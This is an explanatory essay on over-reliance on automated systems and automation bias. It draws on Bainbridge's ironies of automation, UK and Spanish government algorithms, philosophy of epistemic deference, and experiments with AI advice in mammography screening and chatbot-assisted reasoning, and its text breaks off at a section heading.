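# Critical resilience against over-reliance on automated systems

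## What critical resilience means and why it is called for

Critical resilience means that people and institutions maintain their ability to judge and correct the automated systems they use, and to work without them when needed. An automated system is a machine or program, such as an autopilot, a police risk score or a language model, that does or advises on a task a person would otherwise do. Psychologists and engineers were writing about over-reliance on automation in process plants and on flight decks by the early 1980s, and the concern has returned with software that drafts, scores, recommends and acts on a user's behalf.

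Caseworkers in UK immigration enforcement use a Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches records against preset rules and recommends people for a next step, which may be detention or removal. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation. In a statement reproduced by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, the Home Office stresses that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The campaign group Privacy International complained to the regulator about the tool in August 2025. According to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK*, caseworkers must justify a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have more time to revise a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

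A caseworker who accepts or rejects recommendations all day can fail in two ways. The caseworker might accept a recommendation based on an outdated record, leading officers to detain someone they should have left alone. Checking the file again would have prevented that. The other failure takes years. Someone who only ever answers "accept" or "reject" stops assembling a case from the file and reaching a view of it, and may eventually lose the ability to do so, at which point checking the file again would not help. A colleague who joined after the tool arrived may never have learned how. These examples do not show that either failure has happened with IPIC. Caseworkers have an incentive to accept its recommendations, but showing that they accept wrong ones would require comparing their decisions with the correct ones.

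### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will do its job well, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. The two often go together, but people can rely on a system they distrust. A caseworker may distrust a tool and still accept its recommendations because objecting means writing an explanation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The managers' presence presumably did not increase the operators' trust in the automation, but it did get them to use it. A survey of trust therefore cannot replace a measurement of reliance, and urging staff to be more wary will achieve little where the procedure makes it laborious to reject a recommendation.

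Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, or depending on the system so heavily that one cannot cope when it fails. Both of the caseworker's failures are examples of over-reliance. The opposite, under-reliance, means rejecting output that is right.

Over-reliance is harder to count than reliance, as the Spanish police program VioGén shows. When a woman reports violence by a partner, officers ask her a series of questions, enter her answers, and receive a score for the risk of repeat abuse, from none to extreme. The New York Times (2024), in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, reported that officers accept the score about 95% of the time, although they are trained to overrule it when the evidence points elsewhere. The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) gives the same percentage and attributes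 it to a 2014 study. The New York Times also found that in a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to the newspaper's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

Taken together, the 95% and the 55 deaths do not establish that officers accept wrong scores without questioning them. The judicial review started from women who had died, so it cannot show how often a low score is wrong across all cases. In Interior Ministry figures, harm was later reported for about 8% of women scored negligible and 14% of those scored low. The review also does not show whether an officer judging alone would have seen the danger.

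The acceptance rate alone is even less informative. Suppose a system errs in 5 cases out of 100. One reviewer rejects exactly those 5. Another rejects 5 at random, which on average catches 0.25 errors and discards 4.75 correct outputs. The override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change) is 5% for both, even though the first reviewer relies on the system appropriately and the second contributes practically nothing.

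### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote a classic analysis of the slower failure. Her paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aviation. She reports no experiment of her own and argues from the studies then available and her knowledge of control rooms. She begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their job as possible. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

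Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, operators lose their timing and their sense of how strongly to act, so someone who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced again. Takeovers also require more skill than average, because they usually happen when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions.

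Knowledge also fades without regular use. People learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom instruction does not replace that experience. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day depended on those operators' skills, and that later generations would not have them. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time to do this and must decide with minimal information.

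Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer is used because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. Operators can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, even though the designer considered human judgement inadequate for making them.

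Bainbridge concludes from this that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because the less often people have to step in, the less practice they get. She calls this perhaps the final irony. Better engineering does not remove the problem and may well make it worse.

It is less settled how far the analysis applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think it mostly applies, and summarize their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe features that a 1983 control room lacked. The person supervising an agent is often also its user, who wants the task finished and has to approve one request after another. Developers may then train later systems on those approvals, in which case approvals from tired users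 would reward output that is easy to approve. This feedback loop is a conjecture, as they acknowledge by calling it potential, and their evidence for skill loss comes partly from early results and users' own accounts.

Bainbridge attributes the damage to supervisors' loss of practice rather than to supervising itself. A supervisor who regularly does some of the work unaided would keep at least part of that practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who oversee agents.

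### The term and its neighbours

"Critical resilience" is not an established technical term. "Critical" refers to judgement, as in critical thinking, and "resilience" to the ability to carry on when something fails. Recent writers on people and AI use related terms, most of them broader.

The concept closest to critical resilience is "human resilience". *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) defines it as the ability of people and institutions to withstand a shock, continue to act effectively and keep control over the purposes that matter most to them. The paper describes three levels of resilience: a person staying on course under stress, a group whose members can get help and correction from one another, and an organisation that learns from problems and recovers. Much of this concerns how people cope with change at work, so the evidence may not apply to over-reliance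 on automated systems. Liu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which workplace resilience programmes had a modest average effect that faded from 0.26 standard deviations soon afterwards to 0.07 at later follow-up. These programmes taught general resilience, so the results do not show that training helps people catch a machine's mistakes.

Shafiabady uses the term "cognitive resilience" in *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience*, a World Economic Forum opinion article about the reasoning ability of whole societies. In an essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, the legal scholar Fernando Barrio distinguishes resilience from coping more clearly than the other definitions do. He argues that people who learn to phrase their appeals so that an algorithm will accept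 them are coping, and that resilience requires the ability to step outside the system, question its premises and refuse an unjust result.

Critical resilience concerns systems that people use, and Shafiabady expressly rejects reading it as a case for refusing technology. Someone who never consults a risk score cannot over-rely on it, but also gives up whatever the score gets right.

Critical resilience requires discrimination, the ability to tell a wrong output from a right one, and general scepticism does not provide it. If the reviewer who rejected 5 outputs at random grew more suspicious and rejected 10 at random, she would catch half an error on average and throw out 9.5 correct outputs. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge recounts a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added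 to their workload.

Technical robustness is how well a machine keeps working under faults or unusual conditions. It makes failures rarer but does not prepare people for those that remain, and if Bainbridge is right, it gives them less practice.

### Why an institution can lack what its members have

An institution can be unable to correct its systems even when its staff are alert to errors. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes one such case. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office replaced an older border information platform, on which a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time, with Helios. Helios users could not amend records themselves and had to report errors to whoever owned the source data, but the Home Office had set up no dedicated channel for these reports. It had also told staff to leave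 personal information out of them, which made it virtually impossible to tell whose record was wrong.

Staff did notice errors, and between 2 and 11 October 2024 they sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records. The Home Office conceded that other errors may have gone unreported because staff did not know how to report them. A temporary reporting system followed on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had raised over 6,500 incidents through it, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The regulator found that, in the meantime, inaccurate information had led to people being wrongly held for additional checks.

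Helios is a record-sharing system, very different from a language model, and the legal breach concerned data accuracy, but the mechanism applies to other automated systems too. As Liu and colleagues put it, detecting a problem has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect the case. More training in spotting errors would have done little for the border officers in October 2024, who had already spotted errors and needed somewhere to send them.

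Institutions can also lack the capacity in less visible ways. Liu and colleagues observe that a team may look well coordinated but be fragile if every difficult case goes to the same specialist. When that specialist falls ill or retires, the team loses the capacity. Bainbridge's former manual operators were an example involving a whole generation, since each plant had people who could run it by hand but no arrangement for training their replacements.

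### The argument for maintaining it

The case for critical resilience comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Automated systems will sometimes be wrong or unavailable where it matters.
2. Their users often fail to notice.
3. Using the systems weakens the skills people need in order to notice and to cope, or prevents those skills from growing.
4. Training, procedures or institutional measures can reduce these problems at acceptable cost.

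Therefore people and institutions should maintain the capacity to judge, correct and, where needed, do without the automated systems they use.

One objection to the first premise is that systems are improving and that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will need little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. The premise can hold even without this reply, because it requires only that systems occasionally fail with serious consequences, and even a system that never errs can go offline.

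The second and third premises are empirical. Researchers have repeatedly observed people accepting wrong advice, and there is some evidence of skill loss, though its strength varies considerably by field. The two premises also call for different remedies. If users overlooked errors but kept their skills, prompting them to look harder might be enough, but if they had lost the skills, only renewed practice or a working fallback would help.

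A common objection to the third premise is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is still running. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

Most practical decisions depend on the fourth premise, because what counts as "acceptable" varies with the task. Practice without the system takes working time. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring how attentively people review a system's output is a form of workplace surveillance. A police force might reasonably accept these drawbacks for a score that determines how closely officers protect a woman from a violent partner, but hardly anyone would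 accept them for a spelling checker.

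## When relying on an automated system is reasonable

Appropriate reliance means following an automated system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Depending on whether the output is right and whether the person follows it, there are four possible cases:

| | Person follows the output | Person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
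| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A reviewer of an automated system's outputs has two error rates, the share of wrong outputs she follows and the share of right outputs she overrides. Either rate alone is misleading, because she can bring the first to zero by overriding every output or the second to zero by following every output.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only cases where a person first answers correctly alone and then switches to the system's wrong answer. It excludes cases where the first answer already matches the advice, since the person may simply have held the same view. This isolates the system's influence, but an employer who wants errors caught will also care about reviewers who make the same mistake as the system and so approve its answer.

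Nobody can rely on a system appropriately in every case without knowing in advance which outputs are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that standard, someone who follows an accurate system every time is merely complying with it. But if a system errs once in ten thousand cases and its user cannot tell when, compliance is reasonable and can be the best available policy, even though the user over-relies on the system in that one case.

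### When review beats automatic acceptance

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, so that overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the probability that the reviewer overrides a wrong output, and *f* the probability that she overrides a right one. She reaches the right answer by following right outputs, which happens in *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases, or by overriding wrong ones, which happens in (1 − *a*)*c*. Her accuracy is therefore

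*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Accepting everything automatically gives an accuracy of *a*. Review does better only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *af*, or, rearranged, if

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the wrong outputs (*c* = 0.5) and mistakenly overrides one right output in twenty (*f* = 0.05). Over 1,000 cases her work has these effects:

| System's accuracy | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy with review |
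|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 5 of 10 | 49.5 of 990 | 0.9455 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows. With the better system, she has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly override, and she stops being useful once the system's accuracy passes about 0.909. At an accuracy of 0.99, if she still catches half of the errors, she is useful only if she overrides fewer than about one in 200 right answers.

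Human review raises accuracy when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. An organisation can test this by auditing a sample of overrides, provided it can establish the correct answers. It needs a separate sample of accepted outputs to estimate how many errors the reviewer missed.

The formula counts all errors equally, but some often do more harm than others. Suppose the 10 wrong outputs in the second row are all dangerous cases that the system scored as safe, while the reviewer's mistaken overrides lead only to needless precautions. If missing a dangerous case does 20 times as much harm as a needless precaution, correcting 5 cases prevents as much harm as 100 needless precautions would do, while the mistaken overrides add only 49.5. Review is then worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. Tasks with more than two possible answers are harder for the reviewer, who can spot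 a wrong output and still replace it with another wrong answer.

In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials, so they needed a ratio *c*/*f* above 3 to do better than accepting everything. When they saw only the AI's overall recommendation, they overrode 43.8% of wrong outputs and 32.2% of right ones, a ratio of about 1.4. They relied appropriately in 61.8% of trials, whereas accepting everything would have scored 75%. Adding explanations and separate advice for each type of input raised appropriate reliance to 66.9%, because participants followed the AI more often in general. This also increased over-reliance, as they overrode only 35.4% of wrong outputs.

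### Deferring to people who know more

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much people should use their own judgement when someone else knows more. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. His examples include his own beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. If a doctor has good evidence for a diagnosis, and the patient has good reason to think the doctor has made the necessary inquiry, the patient has good reason to believe the diagnosis, even if the patient could not understand the evidence.

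Hardwig says that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. A patient who hears conflicting medical opinions can ask other doctors whom to believe, but should not read up on the problem and diagnose himself.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further and holds that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons, while others would only add it to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the "track-record" argument for Zagzebski's position. If a source is reliably better than you, mixing your own view into its judgement risks pulling you away from the right answer. The reviewer of the 99% accurate system above, for example, would get more cases right by ignoring her doubts.

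Dan Sperber and colleagues argue for vigilance in their 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance*. Learning from others exposes people to error and deception, because a speaker may be incompetent or have interests that conflict with the listener's. Listeners therefore need to assess the speaker's competence and honesty, and to check whether a claim fits with what they already believe. They can do this and still trust others a great deal. Hardwig's patient is vigilant about the source when he asks other doctors about a cardiologist, although he does not evaluate the diagnosis itself.

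### Whether these arguments carry over to machines

In Hardwig's account, a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. An image classifier may give no reasons that anyone could examine, so its users usually have to rely on someone else's test results. They are then trusting the testers and assuming that the current case resembles the ones tested. This is often good enough, and people trust thermometers on much the same basis. It is less secure for a language model, because users ask it about almost anything, and good results on one kind of question may be weak evidence of how it will do on another.

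The usual signs of competence are also less informative. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. It cites the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six nonexistent cases. Hardwig's argument does not excuse those lawyers, because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, whereas a patient cannot repeat the doctor's inquiry. Looking up the citation will catch nearly every invented case and hardly ever reject a real one, so *c* is high and *f* is close to zero.

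Lange believes that the standard objections to replacing one's own reasons become stronger with AI. The user may know something relevant that the system does not take into account, but the system's past success encourages the user to assume that it covers everything. A human expert may visibly hesitate or reason badly, but Lange argues that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. This seems overstated for language models, which can visibly contradict themselves, but it fits a bare risk score well. Finally, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output no longer has any medical reasons for the diagnosis.

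Lange's alternative is to treat the output as one reason among others. In practice his rule amounts to deference with exceptions. Users defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or revisit their deference when:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
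- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last exception is the most important for people who review outputs all day, and the hardest to apply. A police officer who has just heard of a new threat against a woman may know something that her risk score does not reflect, but an officer who only feels uneasy about the score may have no such information. If unease is enough to justify an override, the exception permits the same mistaken overrides that made the reviewer of the 99% accurate system harmful.

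### Should the more accurate party always decide?

The track-record argument could be extended to letting whichever is more accurate, the person or the system, make the decision. Where that is the system, human review costs money and adds errors. This is a strong argument for some narrow tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Without a specialist re-reading the images at the point of care, the system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed in advance.

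A person or system that is more accurate on average may still do worse in many individual cases. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment on classifying images of birds in which the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Leaving every decision to the people, the more accurate party, would have lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. The same experimenters used the same design for spotting fake hotel reviews. There the AI scored 73%, people 55%, and people with advice 69%, so people's overrides did more harm than good. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system, which fits both results.

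A second judge is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a system and a reviewer are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, but if their errors coincide completely, both are wrong in 10% and the reviewer corrects nothing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may not be independent, since both can draw on the same publications, data and conventional ideas. This weakens the case for human review and makes agreement between person and machine less reassuring than it looks.

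Shared errors are another reason not to defer to automated systems in every case. Ibrahim and colleagues note that if several organisations adopt the same AI system, a single weakness can cause failures in all of them. Separate human judges also make mistakes, but probably not all the same ones.

Some questions have no agreed right answer, so *a* has no value in the formula. Ibrahim and colleagues give life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements as examples. Many official decisions are partly like this. A score may predict how likely a man is to attack his partner again, but someone still has to decide how much police time that risk justifies and how far to restrict his movements.

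Sánchez contrasts the unassisted clinician, who is identifiable and accountable for a diagnosis, with algorithmic support, which spreads accountability across developers, deployers and users. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible, but a weaker reason to have that person review every output. Someone who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones can take the blame for a decision without improving it. A hospital could instead hold a manager responsible for choosing the system, testing it and withdrawing it if necessary.

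### Evidence from clinical trials

To find out what the human adds, researchers need to compare people using a system with the system alone. The largest trial discussed here, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), did not make this comparison. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that examinations with a risk score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two.

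Sánchez reports that the AI-supported procedure detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and that come to light before the next round or within two years. The difference may be due to chance, but the result ruled out AI support being worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were equally rare.

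This is good evidence for relying on that AI within that procedure. But MASAI had no AI-only group, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed or whether they prevented errors the AI would have made alone. It also did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

Another design keeps the human and machine judgements separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so they could not copy its errors in their readings. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers found this procedure superior to the conventional one.

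A much smaller trial did test the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, alongside their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources. Graders scored the diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

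The scores do not show that the physicians ignored good advice. The researchers had refined their prompt for the model, while the physicians received no training in prompting, so some may never have obtained the answers that GPT-4 gave the researchers. The 92% also comes from only three runs on six cases, in a secondary analysis. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight, since clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the cases. The model therefore did not have to interview a patient or decide which facts mattered.

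### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

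Most of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and draws on 420 papers. The results were similar. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may change. The second comparison also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. Still, two largely separate bodies of research found the same shortfall, so it is unlikely to be limited to older systems.

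These averages do not show that people should leave decisions to AI. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better. The 2026 analysis found better results in studies with some division of labour, but this is a correlation across different studies. MASAI divided the work in a limited way, using the AI's score to determine which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

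Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more optimistic reading of the older experiments. A typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback. When participants received both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations, though the estimate is compatible with no gain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations.

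None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, it will help most in jobs where people soon find out whether they were right. Many reviewers don't find out soon. For example, a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer until it becomes apparent, up to two years later. In that respect, the experiments without feedback may be closer to ordinary work than Berger and colleagues' criticism implies.

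## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice and missing what the system misses

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a fire warning light comes on, without checking the instruments that show the engine running normally. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour because the software marked nothing on the image.

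Complacency means checking a system less often than its reliability warrants. A plant operator who looks at a gauge once a shift, when the controller fails often enough to warrant hourly checks, is complacent even if nothing goes wrong that day. Romeo and Conti (2025) use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, and note that researchers disagree on whether the two are separate phenomena. The distinction still has some practical value. Telling a radiologist to look more often would not help if she had studied the whole image and then dismissed her own suspicion because the software had not flagged it.

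### Why reliable systems are hard to check

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in their 1990s research on aircraft cockpits. They saw it as a mental shortcut in which pilots used the automated cue instead of gathering and comparing information themselves. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave more weight to attention. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both arise from how people distribute their attention.

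People with several tasks attend to the ones that seem to need it, and a system that is usually right seems to need little attention. Suppose a checker spends two minutes on each output and recognises every error she sees. If one output in 10 is wrong, she will find an error about every 20 minutes, but if only one in 500 is wrong, finding one will take nearly 17 hours of checking on average. Long before then, she may have turned to other work or be checking without expecting to find anything.

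This suggests that the earlier comparison between a 90% and a 99% accurate system overstated the value of human review. It assumed that the reviewer caught half of the wrong outputs from both. If the attentional account is right, she would probably catch a smaller share of the better system's errors, and her review would lose its value even sooner.

Attention only partly explains automation bias. According to Romeo and Conti, earlier reviewers found the bias even in people who had only one task, and found that undue trust was more likely when it was harder to verify that the system was working correctly. People also try to save effort when deciding, and they favour evidence that fits what they already believe. A person can therefore see the evidence against a recommendation and still give it too little weight.

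### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Sánchez describes the best-known medical experiment, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the experimenters had written the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

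| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the baseline of roughly 80% is the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice. The drop therefore includes both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones, so it does not measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone.

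In a later eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The cancers they missed with the AI were omission errors, and many were cancers they could find when working alone. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors, so Sánchez treats the result as an early signal.

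Other experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond mammography. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites one in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In another experiment it cites, an AI pathology assistant improved performance overall but misled readers on hard cases. Wrong advice also misled physicians who had completed an AI literacy course.

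### Reasoning with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave members of the public seven reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

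Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked before typing their own answer. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short, confident explanation. Shaw and Nave preregistered their hypotheses for all three experiments.

The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without the chatbot. The rest could consult it, and did so on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Compared with the group without a chatbot, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 14 points lower when it was wrong (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include questions on which participants never opened the chatbot,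 so the effect was presumably larger when they did.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. A related experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that people with AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

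In the second experiment, with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the limit reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Participants with a correct chatbot and little time were therefore still more accurate than those with no chatbot and no time limit. Participants followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but those with the limit were less likely to reach the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

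The third experiment, with 450 participants, tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Since the group received payment and feedback together, the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the improvement.

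This is encouraging, but the table above suggests that part of the gain came from people trying harder on every question, with or without advice. Payment and feedback improved accuracy by nearly 22 points without the chatbot, but by only about 15 when the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice lowered the motivated participants' accuracy by about 19 points from what they achieved alone, compared with about 12 for the control group. The comparison is rough because each participant answered only one question without the chatbot.

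Shaw and Nave also pooled the three experiments with a small online replication, totaling 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73.2% of trials, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but answered wrongly in 7.1%. With payment and feedback, the rate of adopting wrong answers fell to 57.9%.

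Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had over four times the odds of adopting a wrong answer instead of correcting it. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute test of reasoning ability had odds nearly two-thirds lower, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking were also less likely to do so. The result for trust is more consistent than the result for reasoning ability, which did not predict who followed the chatbot in the second experiment. But participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

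Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a mental task to an external aid, such as a calculator, but remains in charge. Their measure cannot fully separate the two because it counts every adopted wrong answer as surrender. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Someone who reasoned their way to the usual mistake and then saw that the chatbot gave the same answer would therefore count as having surrendered. The drop in accuracy compared with people working alone is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 73.2% figure.

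### What people accept from chatbots in ordinary use

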